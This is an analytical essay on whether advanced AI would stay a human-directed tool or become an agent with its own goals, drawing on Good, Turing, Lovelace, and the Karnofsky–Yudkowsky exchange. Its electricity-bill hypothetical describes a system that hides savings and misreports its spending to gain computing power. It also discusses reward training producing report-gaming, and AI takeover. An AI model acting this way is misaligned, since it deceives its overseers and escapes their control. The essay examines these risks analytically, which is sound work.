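# Will the intelligence explosion resemble today's general-purpose computers, doing many jobs at human direction?

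## The claim and the terms it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a period in which machines improve machine intelligence so effectively that each advance speeds up the next and progress becomes very fast. People who take the idea seriously disagree about what sort of machine would result. Computers already render the frames of an animated film, or search billions of web pages in under a second, far better than any person could, but only because a studio or a user asked them to. When the film is done, the machines sit idle until someone loads another job. One can also imagine a machine that pursues its own projects, buying computers and running experiments for some end that no customer, owner or programmer had in mind.

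The computer view is that an intelligence explosion would yield more of what the film studio has. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation someone programs it to do, so people can use it for many purposes. On the computer view, far more intelligent machines would be used in the same way for science, engineering and management, with people still choosing the purposes. The rival view is that the machines would act for themselves. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a study guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader was puzzled that the rival view comes so naturally. The reader wrote that existing software seems docile, yet people picture advanced AI as "like humans, only more so" and hardly ever as "like software, only more so".

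Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, partly supports the comparison with computers. He thinks important trends in AI may involve "boring" business computing more than animal-like agents, and he cites drones, smartphones and social networking, where AI was one component alongside a great deal of ordinary software engineering. But he also thinks it nearly inevitable that digital intelligence will eventually outpace biological humans, and that people will at some point have to hand over control to something faster. So a person can accept that the technology will resemble computing and still doubt that people will keep directing it.

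### Good's argument

The standard argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it, the steps are roughly these:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
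3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Repeating this produces an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The move to step 3 is easier to see if people built the first ultraintelligent machine themselves. The machine is by definition a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. This step requires only skill at designing machines. A machine that beat people at that one task would start the same loop even if it were mediocre at poetry. Step 4 also requires each round of improvement to be large enough to drive the next, which Thorstad disputes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

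The docility condition applies only to step 5. The first four steps work equally well for an obedient machine and for one with its own aims, but whether people can safely stop inventing things depends on docility. Good did not argue that the machine would be docile. His condition is also odd because it requires the machine to *tell* people how to control it, which assumes that the answer is honest and that people can act on it.

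His earlier writings deal more with who is in charge, and they describe both machines that serve human aims and a machine that might have wishes of its own. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, with results anywhere between Utopia and extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", so people would supply the aim and the machines would do the rest. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined educating a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. He called such machines oracles and wanted there eventually to be just one, under the control of the United Nations. The same essay considers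 a "selfish" machine that might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

In the 1962 essay, Good also questioned the saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought the saying was becoming less convincing because programs had started to prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which treats the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles. The method was surprising, but proving theorems was still the programmers' purpose, so a surprising method is not by itself evidence that a machine has goals of its own.

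Good refers only to machines in his own definition, but later statements of the idea often specify agents. Thorstad, for example, defines the singularity hypothesis as a claim about "self-improving artificial agents", though his objections concern how fast intelligence could grow and do not depend on the word "agents".

### Recursive self-improvement

Good's loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but the word "self" misleads people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level ability to superintelligence, defines the process as AI aiding its own research and development, which leads to better AI, which aids research further. According to a footnote, the "self" is structural, meaning that the process refers back to itself, and it could equally be called auto-improvement.

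Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred changes to the software a laboratory uses to train its models. Engineers test them, keep eight, and train a new model with the improved software. The new model makes better proposals, and the engineers keep fifteen. This is recursive self-improvement because AI helped make a better AI, which then contributed more. It counts even though people decided what to keep at every point and no program rewrote itself.

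*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models loops like this one mathematically. It covers the whole research system, which includes the AI models, the processes for evaluating, training and deploying their successors, and sometimes human researchers. Its quantities include the recursive gain, which is how much stronger AI would raise later research productivity if nothing downstream held it back, and the delay before an improvement leads to greater productivity. How well the loop closes, which the paper calls operational closure, depends on the development process and not only on how autonomous the models are. Closure can be high even with many people involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. In the laboratory above, engineers would lengthen the delay if they took a month over each test, and would waste some of the gain if they threw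 out good proposals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also allow the loop to run through people, evaluators and hardware, and treat autonomous self-improvement as a special case.

In practice, researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) documents its use for a model that revises its own answer, a model that trains on its own output, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that carries out AI research by itself. The survey also reports a continuum proposed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It starts with people writing all the code and moves through chatbots that help them, agents that write code alone, and agents that delegate to other agents, up to agents that design and train their successors. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore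 depend on which part of this range is meant.

### Tools, oracles and agents

Tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. According to the online forum LessWrong, the term is Holden Karnofsky's, and his example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. An oracle is a system confined to answering questions, such as a pocket calculator, which is superhuman within a very narrow range. Agent AI chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. A separate agent is agent AI that pursues goals its users did not give it, the outcome that the computer view denies. "Users" has to include the people who build and configure the system, because a program that steers customers toward the vendor's products serves the vendor's purpose rather than the customers'.

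Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines tool AI more broadly, as AI that enhances human capabilities under guaranteed control, and gives advanced coding assistants as an example. But an assistant that edits and runs programs for an hour without asking is agent AI under the narrower definition, however closely it follows instructions.

I think most of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which mixes three questions:

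- Who sets the purpose of the work? Setting it, whether once at the start or repeatedly, is *direction*.
- Who approves each step? *Approval* is a person's permission for a particular step before it takes effect.
- Does the system have goals that its users did not give it?

Grace partly makes this separation. Bostrom had sorted advanced AI into types that include the oracle, the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue possibly long-range aims. Grace suggested that two dimensions underlie these types: oversight, the degree to which people have a continuing say, and goal-directedness, how consistently a system uses its abilities to reach one outcome across changing circumstances. A system can lack oversight without being goal-directed. Grace imagines an AI that reads scientific papers all day and writes good science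 books, unsupervised and without aiming for any particular result.

The two dimensions leave out where the goals came from. A loyal bookkeeper and an embezzler may both work unsupervised and be highly goal-directed, but the difference between them matters to an employer.

### One request under four arrangements

Take the request "cut this building's electricity bill", which a building manager gives to a capable AI system.

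In the *advice only* case, the system reads the meter data and the supplier's prices, finds that the air conditioning cools two empty floors every night, and recommends a new schedule. The manager may adopt, change or ignore the recommendation, and a person has to make any change in the building.

Under *action with approval*, the system can now operate the thermostats and the supplier account, but it has to ask first. For example, it proposes turning off the cooling on the fourth floor from ten at night, and does so once the manager agrees. How much this protects the manager depends on how much each approval covers. The manager can easily judge a change to one thermostat, but approving a bundle of four hundred changes on a Friday afternoon may give very little protection.

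*Action toward an assigned goal.* The manager asks for a 15% cut, says that the offices must stay between 19 and 24 degrees, and leaves. The system adjusts equipment every few minutes and switches to a cheaper contract. It may also seek access to the tenants' calendars to predict which rooms will be empty. That access is an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another. Sienicki and Sienicki note that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system in the same way, but add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power. The system can also do damage while pursuing only the goal it was given. If the manager forgot to mention the server room, the system may turn off the cooling there overnight.

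In *action toward a goal of the system's own*, the system has the same access, but training has left it with an objective nobody intended, such as obtaining as much computing power as it can. It cuts the bill because a satisfied manager will leave it running. It finds savings of 20% but lowers the bill by only 15%, then spends the difference on rented servers and leaves that out of its reports.

| Arrangement | Who sets the purpose | Who approves each step | Goals its users did not give it |
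|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The manager | The manager, who also carries it out | None |
| Action with approval | The manager | The manager | None |
| Action toward an assigned goal | The manager | Nobody | None |
| Action toward a goal of its own | The manager in name, the system in fact | Nobody | Computing power |

A system with an assigned goal and a system with its own goal could look identical to the manager for months, since both deliver the 15%. They would behave differently when the manager changed the target or withdrew access to the calendars. A system working only toward the assigned goal would have no use for the calendars once the task ended, while a system with its own goal might try to keep whatever served that goal. An advice-only system could also have its own goal and slant its recommendations to serve it, which is why Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be a full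 agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

### Four parts of the claim

The computer view is several claims at once, and different evidence bears on each.

**The machines will be general.** One system, or a connected group of systems, will do many kinds of work, just as one computer can now run both a payroll and a flight simulator. The relevant evidence is the range of tasks that AI systems handle well. Good's loop does not require generality, since skill at designing machines would be enough to start it.

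**Purposes will come from people.** This is the part of the claim about direction, and it would be false if an AI acted as a separate agent with its own purposes. Relevant evidence includes records of what people ask deployed systems to do and experiments that test whether models have goals that no one gave them.

**People will keep approving steps.** This could turn out to be false even if people still set every purpose. Systems like the one that was given a target and left alone would then become common. Whether they would still resemble today's computers depends partly on what counts as a step, since no one approves the individual instructions a processor executes now. The relevant evidence is how often people check what AI systems are about to do, and what they lose by waiting for the check.

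**Growth can be explosive without a separate agent.** Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to the habit of modelling superintelligence as a rational, utility-directed agent. If he is right, very capable AI need not take that form. *From AGI to ASI* associates an explosive transition particularly with systems that improve themselves fully autonomously, but such research could run without anyone approving its steps and still work toward an end that people chose. The open questions are whether the self-improvement loop can run fast enough with people in it and, if it cannot, whether removing them also changes whose goals it serves.

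## What the history of computing shows

Much of the case for the computer view rests on computers' track record. They overtook people at arithmetic, then at chess and route planning, and after each gain they still ran whatever program someone loaded. Since this pattern has held through so many jumps in ability, it may well hold through the next one. How far to trust it depends on why it held and whether those reasons apply to the systems people build now.

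### One machine for any purpose

In the 19th century the mathematician Charles Babbage designed two calculating machines, and Lovelace (1843), in *Notes by the Translator*, explained the difference between them. The Difference Engine could only add repeatedly, to produce tables for sailors and astronomers. The Analytical Engine, which Babbage never finished, would take instructions from punched cards like those that controlled the patterns woven on the Jacquard loom. Until an operator put in the cards, the engine would be in a "neutral or zero state", ready for any function the operator wanted. Lovelace thought it might even compose music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could process.

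Ada Lovelace's best-known remark is that the Analytical Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. This is very nearly the computer view, about a century before anyone built an electronic computer. She meant that people had to know which operations the engine should carry out, but not the answers, so it might settle questions that people kept getting wrong. One of her examples was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 coefficients. The calculations matched exactly for only 101 coefficients and differed in sign for fourteen.

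Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave the idea of a machine for any purpose its mathematical form. His machine reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. A table lists, for each condition and symbol, what to print, which way to move and which condition comes next. One of his examples has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

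1. Print 0 and move right.
2. Move right again.
3. Print 1 and move right.
4. Move right again and return to the first condition.

Turing then rewrote this table as a string of letters, and the letters as one long whole number. He described a universal machine that reads any such table from its own tape and does what the machine in the table would have done. People now call the table a program and the universal machine a computer. Andrew Hodges explains in *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that a machine of a certain fixed complexity is enough even for harder tasks, and that longer jobs only need more storage.

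Universality explains why one machine can serve so many purposes, but it doesn't guarantee that people will always choose those purposes. A universal machine can run any program, including one that pursues goals its users did not give it, if such a program is possible. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used much the same reasoning against Lovelace. He argued that if some digital machine could think for itself, the Analytical Engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed and the right program, because the engine was universal. Lovelace had good reason to say that nobody had seen originality in the engine, but she had no proof that it was incapable of it. Turing also noticed that Lovelace said the engine could do whatever we know how to order it to do, without saying it could do only that, although people usually repeat her remark as if she had.

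Turing's 1936 paper contains an early version of the question about approval. Turing defined automatic machines, which run without help, and "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice. He set choice machines aside because he wanted to define a purely mechanical procedure. A word processor that prompts the user to save a file before closing is briefly a choice machine, and a thermostat is an automatic one. Both kinds are possible, so the mathematics doesn't determine how often people will want to be asked.

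### How far ahead computers already are

To render a frame of an animated film, a program follows light backwards from the camera. It sends a line through a pixel into the modelled scene, finds the first surface the line hits, works out how that surface reflects light, and follows the reflection to the next surface. Light scatters in many directions, so one path per pixel gives a speckled picture, and the program averages a large number of them. With round figures, the work for one frame comes to roughly this:

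- 1,920 × 1,080 pixels is about 2.07 million pixels.
- 1,000 light paths for each pixel makes 2.07 billion paths.
- Five surfaces along each path makes about 10.4 billion steps.

Suppose a person could do each step in a minute. This is generous, since finding the nearest surface may mean ruling out millions of others. At 2,000 working hours a year, the person would finish the frame in about 86,000 years. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, which would take about 11 billion years. A processor that does a billion steps a second is 60 billion times faster than the person and needs about ten seconds for the frame. Real frames can take a processor hours, because hair, skin and smoke require much more elaborate calculations, but these would slow the person down too.

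Search engines have a similar advantage. They compile an index in advance that lists the pages containing each word, so they don't have to read the web for every query. A clerk who spent a minute on each of ten billion pages would need about 83,000 working years to compile that index. If two words each appear on 100 million pages, finding the pages with both can require checking 200 million entries, which would take the clerk about another 28 working years at one entry a second. A search engine divides the lists among many machines, skips most of the entries and answers in a fraction of a second.

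Rendering software is far better than people at computing images, but the studio still chooses the film. Being much better at a task does not by itself give a system a purpose of its own. Rendering is a poor model of human approval, though, because nobody approves the individual light paths. Studio staff review the finished frames and send some back.

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), the Noahpinion blogger Noah Smith argues that language models made computers superintelligent by adding the main thing they lacked, roughly human-level ability with language, patterns and concepts. Computers were already far beyond people in speed and memory, he argues, and his historical example is the four-colour theorem. In the 1970s mathematicians worked out that they could prove it by checking a very large number of cases, and a computer did the checking.

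Although this resembles the computer view, Smith also warns that AI might take control of the planet. He bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and complete automation of the industry that produces AI. He suggests restricting one or more of these as a precaution. Smith therefore accepts that AI resembles computers, but he thinks whether people stay in charge depends on how much they connect it to and whether they let it run unattended.

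### Software that asks and software that does not

The plainest statement of the track-record argument is Holden Karnofsky's, from 2012. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to take the form of an agent. As *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, practically all software developed so far can run as a tool and usually does. Software also keeps overtaking people in surprising new areas. Tool AI should therefore be the default picture of AI with general abilities. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. On the show it answered by itself, but its operators could as easily have had it display its leading candidate answers with a score for each. (He also argued that programmers can separate working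 out an action from carrying it out, which is a claim about design more than about history.)

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), the Singularity Institute's answer to Holden Karnofsky, lists software that acts without first showing a person a suggestion. Computers move data around their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix or brake a wheel to stop a skid, factory robots move their arms, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook these cases because they notice only the small share of software built to interact with them. Readers of Karnofsky's argument also gave autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers as examples.

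Karnofsky was counting applications that a person opens and uses, while Yudkowsky was counting lines of code. Their examples also bear on different questions, as the table shows.

| Software | Who sets the purpose | Who approves each step |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The traveller | The traveller, who does the driving |
| Film renderer | The studio | Nobody, though staff review the frames |
| Memory allocation | The makers of the operating system | Nobody |
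| Engine control | The car's designers | Nobody |
| Factory robot | The manufacturer using it | Nobody |
| Trading program | The trading firm | Nobody, within limits the firm sets |

A third column, for goals that users did not supply, would read "none" in every row. Yudkowsky's counterexamples seriously weaken the idea that software normally seeks approval, but none of them is a separate agent. For example, a trading program that loses a fortune in a minute is still pursuing the profit its owners asked for.

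Karnofsky could reply that he said software *can* run as a tool, which is true even of memory allocation. But if a computer makes a million allocations in a second and its owner takes two seconds to approve each one, that second of work takes about 23 days. That software can ask for approval is weak evidence that people will have it ask when asking slows it down this much. Yudkowsky argued more generally that involving a person is a trade-off, and that more often than not human advice is too burdensome to get or adds too little. Tomasik gives stock trading as a case where people already cannot keep up with the machines, although human traders still handled the more complex work when he wrote.

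### Chess teams of people and programs

In chess, the trade-off has shifted over time. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. When both used programs, they drew the match 3–3. Both programs caught tactical errors, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer helped him much.

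For a while, humans and computers played chess better together than either did alone. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an open tournament for human-computer teams, against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were good at choosing which program to consult for each position and at getting the programs to look deeper. In a 2014 tournament, mixed teams still won 53 games, while programs playing alone won 42.

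Chess programs kept improving, while human players did not. The best programs now lead the best players by at least 700 points on the Elo scale, although the comparison is rough because they seldom play each other. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point, so a 700-point lead gives 98%. A grandmaster who overrules such a program is usually making a mistake. People once chose the moves themselves, later chose among a program's suggestions, and now choose little besides the program, the hardware and how long it runs. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky had described hybrid chess programs as an exception, found mainly where machines cannot yet do something that people can.

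Human approval thus lost nearly all its value in chess, while human direction was unaffected. The programs still play to win because their developers built them for that, and they still play only when someone starts a game. Directing a program without approving its moves is unusually easy in chess, though, because the rules define winning completely and nobody has to keep explaining what a good result is. A hospital manager who asked for "better care" would have to keep explaining, and some of the manager's approvals would be a way of working out what the request meant.

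### Tools that improve tools

An intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines, and computing has had those for a long time. A program is a string of symbols, so another program can work on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing expected as early as 1946 that programmers would hand the mechanical parts of their job to the computer. Compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, now do this. An optimising compiler can also translate its own code to produce a faster compiler. But when the faster compiler translates the same code again, it produces the same instructions, so the improvement stops after one round.

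In 2010, the software engineer Ramez Naam described a larger loop, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel designs its processors with big teams of engineers and computers. Faster processors make the design computers more powerful, so the engineers can run more sophisticated simulations and the design software can take over more of their work. This helps them produce the next generation of processors. Naam calls such combinations of people and machines self-improving superintelligences. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Naam attributes this to negative feedback, which slows positive feedback in the real world.

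One such brake is work that faster computers don't speed up. Suppose a new chip takes 100 weeks to design, 40 of them spent on simulations and 60 on work that only engineers can do. Doubling the speed of the computers cuts the total to 80 weeks. Another doubling cuts it to 70, and the next to 65. However fast the computers become, the total never falls below 60. Even if a sufficiently capable AI could do the engineers' part too, Vinding doubts that this would be enough, because other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy, would soon limit progress instead. He thinks the question is ultimately whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

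The economist Robin Hanson discussed a deliberate attempt at such a loop in a 2008 blog post, *Engelbart as UberTool?*. "UberTool" was his name for an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so effectively that it outgrows its competitors. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory developed the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own inventions to make further inventions, a strategy he called bootstrapping. In 1968 the team demonstrated on-screen editing, hyperlinks and video conferencing in a single system. These ideas later spread through the whole industry, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of its competitors. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools helped the engineers but did not improve their brains, which did most of the inventing.

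That reply applies equally to Intel. Both loops depended on people who were not getting any smarter, so they are good evidence about tools that assist human designers but much weaker evidence about a system that takes over the designing. Karnofsky thought that even then the result need not be an agent, because people could put a tool AI through a set number of rounds of powerful self-improvement and get a better tool.

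A separate doubt is how much each gain in intelligence would improve a machine's design skill. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten raised it in a 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over several decades, computing power grew about 60% a year, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total, and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace. But the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would produce only steady growth in its ability to design a successor.

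Suppose machine intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate proportional to the machine's skill as a designer. If design skill is proportional to *I*, then dI/dt = kI, and *I* grows exponentially. If design skill is proportional only to the logarithm of *I*, then dI/dt = k log I, and after a long time *T* intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T. Under the second equation, intelligence multiplies by about 2.2 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of time. Under the first, it multiplies by the same factor in the second 1,000 units as it did in the first 1,000.

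Much depends on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic, so each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.8 (ignoring draws) at any starting rating. Steady growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows whether skill at designing AI behaves more like the rating or more like the odds. Felten did not claim to know, but he found diminishing returns very plausible and thought even the possibility cast real doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

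The doubt has persisted despite much progress. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), Smith observes that daily life has changed little even though an AI model has just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. He cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who suggests that raising intelligence is less like building a tower higher than like making a ball rounder, so the gains shrink as the ball nears a perfect sphere. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think chance alone prevents anyone from forecasting elections much better than trained people already do. Smith accepts that an individual mind may have a ceiling, but he points out that people can keep building data centres and running more AI systems side by side. Felten's equations leave out that kind of growth because they follow the intelligence of a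 single machine.

Diminishing returns would slow or prevent an explosion, and slower growth would give people more time to check what AI systems do. But slower growth would not determine whose goals those systems pursue, because an AI could improve by 5% a year and still be a separate agent.

### From written programs to trained ones

When programmers write a route planner, they specify what counts as a good route, so anyone can learn the program's purpose by reading the code. Developers of a modern AI model instead choose the data, the tasks and a way of scoring the results. A training process then adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve, so what the finished model will aim for isn't written in the code.

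Turing foresaw this difference in 1950. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, and said its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the saying that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do "appears strange" once machines learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him two years earlier imagining that he would let such a system run for some time and then break in as "a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress it had made, much as an inspector tests pupils because he can't directly observe what they know.

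His definition of reward shows how an unintended goal could arise. A reward makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again, whether or not the teacher intended it. Suppose a developer trains a system to cut electricity bills and rewards it whenever its monthly report shows a saving. Training might produce a system that saves electricity, or one that just writes reports showing savings. Both would earn the reward, and a developer who sees only the reports could not tell them apart.

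This weakens the induction from past software. Suppose each program is a ball drawn from an urn, and a million in a row have had no goals of their own. The usual rule for such cases puts the chance that the next ball is different at about one in a million, but it assumes that the next ball comes from the same urn. That assumption may well fail for models whose aims emerged from training, since the past programs had a purpose that someone wrote down.

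The argument has a second weakness, which would remain even if every past program had been a trained one. An observation supports one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first. People who expect advanced AI to have goals of its own do not expect a payroll program to have any, since it cannot form a plan or recognise that it has an owner. They are as confident as their opponents that payroll programs will be docile, so even a million examples of such programs do not favour either side.

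Some of computing's track record applies to trained models. A trained model is still a file of numbers running on ordinary computers, so its owners can copy it, stop it and decide what to connect it to, at least as long as it does nothing to prevent them. As rendering software shows, great skill at a task is not in itself evidence of a goal beyond that task. The record can also include systems that were trained. Spam filters learn from examples, and many of the best chess programs now judge positions with a trained network. These components score an email or a position and then stop, and their long record of safe operation is evidence about other components that do the same.

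The rival view also rests on an induction from past cases, and that induction is no sounder. Until recently, every known mind with broad abilities belonged to an animal, and animals look after their own interests because evolution favoured ancestors that did. AI training has rewarded other things, such as answering questions and finishing assignments. There is no long record of trained systems that make plans and act on them for days with little supervision, which are the systems the two views disagree about.

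## Whether planning can be separated from acting

Karnofsky's other argument for tool AI is about how programs work, so it does not depend on whether trained models will behave like past software. A program that chooses well has to compare its options before it acts. If the comparison is a separate step, a programmer can keep that step and change the next one so that the program displays the best option and leaves the acting to a person. If this holds at every level of ability, people could use an extremely capable planner and still require their approval before any of its proposals is carried out.

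### Reporting a plan instead of executing it

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool and an agent start with the same instruction to calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky was not highly confident that every intelligent system could be made to report its calculation instead of acting on it, but it seemed to him that any such system would have to list and score its options before acting.

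He had worked out the idea in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who put the chance of a fatal AI disaster in double digits. The shortest program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) has two lines, one that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and one that prints the prediction. A longer program, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also searches for the best action. Given the request to cut a building's electricity bill, it would work like this:

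1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the manager's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand what a speaker wants as well as a person does.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through a fixed list of actions, such as changing the cooling schedule or switching supplier.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what each action would lead to. The method of prediction is about as good as a person's, but it runs on better hardware and draws on more data than anyone could read.
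4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` gives the predicted outcome a score.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` compares the score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores it along with the action.
6. `report($leading_action)` displays the winner in an interface like Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions.

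A programmer who wanted an agent would replace `report` with a command to execute the action. Everything above that line could stay the same.

Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe the reporting version as wanting anything. It calculates which action would maximise P, but none of its instructions is to maximise P, so it has no reason to deceive the manager. He contrasted it with the oracle that other writers had imagined, an AI that people keep locked in a box and that, unlike a tool, has its own goals to pursue if someone lets it out. He still told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. His argument therefore covers only the risk from goals that users did not supply, and not the risk from users with bad goals.

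Tallinn's main worry was about what people might connect to the program. He imagined a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the oracle which data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they hook the car up to it, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. It has since become both. Developers routinely place a language model inside a short loop that asks what to do next, runs the answer as a command and feeds back the result. If a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by changing one line, someone else can change the line back. (The writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will, because agents outperform tools.)

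### Self-improvement without an agent

Many of Karnofsky's critics expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and they thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky suggested that people could stop the process after a set number of rounds. He also argued that people would have a powerful tool before the self-improvement began, or at least as soon, because software that can design AI better than people can is probably already capable enough to be one.

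His reason was that a program can't improve itself without a way to recognise an improvement. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because programmers know the rules and can simulate as many games as they like. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the whole world to learn general intelligence this way. Otherwise its makers would have to understand intelligence well enough to define what counts as a better version, and then they could write that version themselves. He also pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. A good enough method of turning data into predictions could do the same, so even a very sudden jump in ability need not involve an agent.

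The part about trial and error now looks wrong. Developers train general models partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, without a perfect simulation of the world or a formal theory of intelligence. The prediction about order has held up better, since chatbots that answered general questions were in wide use before AI did much AI research. But this order does not guarantee that people will keep using AI as a tool.

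Another objection was that a planner needs data, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data as fixed, apart from perhaps a few safe operations such as querying a database. If more data would help, it recommends collecting them and explains why. He added that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once these had been shown to work as intended. This is a sensible way to run such a system, but it could also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

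### What the pseudocode leaves out

Yudkowsky's main reply was that the program is short because its function names hide the hard parts. He counted four "magical" components, meaning parts whose workings nobody had described: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, finding good plans, and explaining them.

The first two are also hard for an agent. If a tool misreads "cut the bill" as permission to let the pipes freeze, it will recommend a bad plan, but the manager may notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent that made the same mistake would carry out the plan itself. Yudkowsky did not deny that routing plans through a person might help, but he thought building a safe planner would take almost the same expertise as building a safe agent.

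Searching for plans is harder than it looks, because no program can check every possible plan. With ten options at each of thirty steps there are 10^30 plans, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 32,000 years. Route planners avoid this by using an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to explore first. Faster versions no longer guarantee the best route, only one within a known factor of its length, such as 1.5 times. The plan a user sees therefore depends on which plans the search method can find easily, as well as on the request.

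Yudkowsky argued that for harder problems, the search itself has to be inventive. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that improved on this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. In an earlier essay, he had argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Karnofsky found that argument vague and said it did not address the comparison with ordinary software.

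Karnofsky seems to be right about programs with a fixed amount of hardware. A chess program constantly chooses which moves to examine without trying to obtain more processors. Planning is harder to separate from acting when the planner can rent servers or run experiments while working out its answer. Tallinn gave an extreme example when he said that an oracle's calculations must not turn the whole planet into computing hardware. Removing the final `execute` command would not prevent that, because the harm would come before the program reported anything.

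### Plans that people cannot check

The explaining function matters most for human approval. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky's other example was an oracle that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the predicted shape, so they would have to trust the oracle.

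This example is weaker now than it was in 2012. Programs such as AlphaFold predict protein shapes, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and a simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. But a test of the protein's shape would not reveal a side effect that appears after ten years, and the only way to test a plan to reorganise an economy may be to carry it out.

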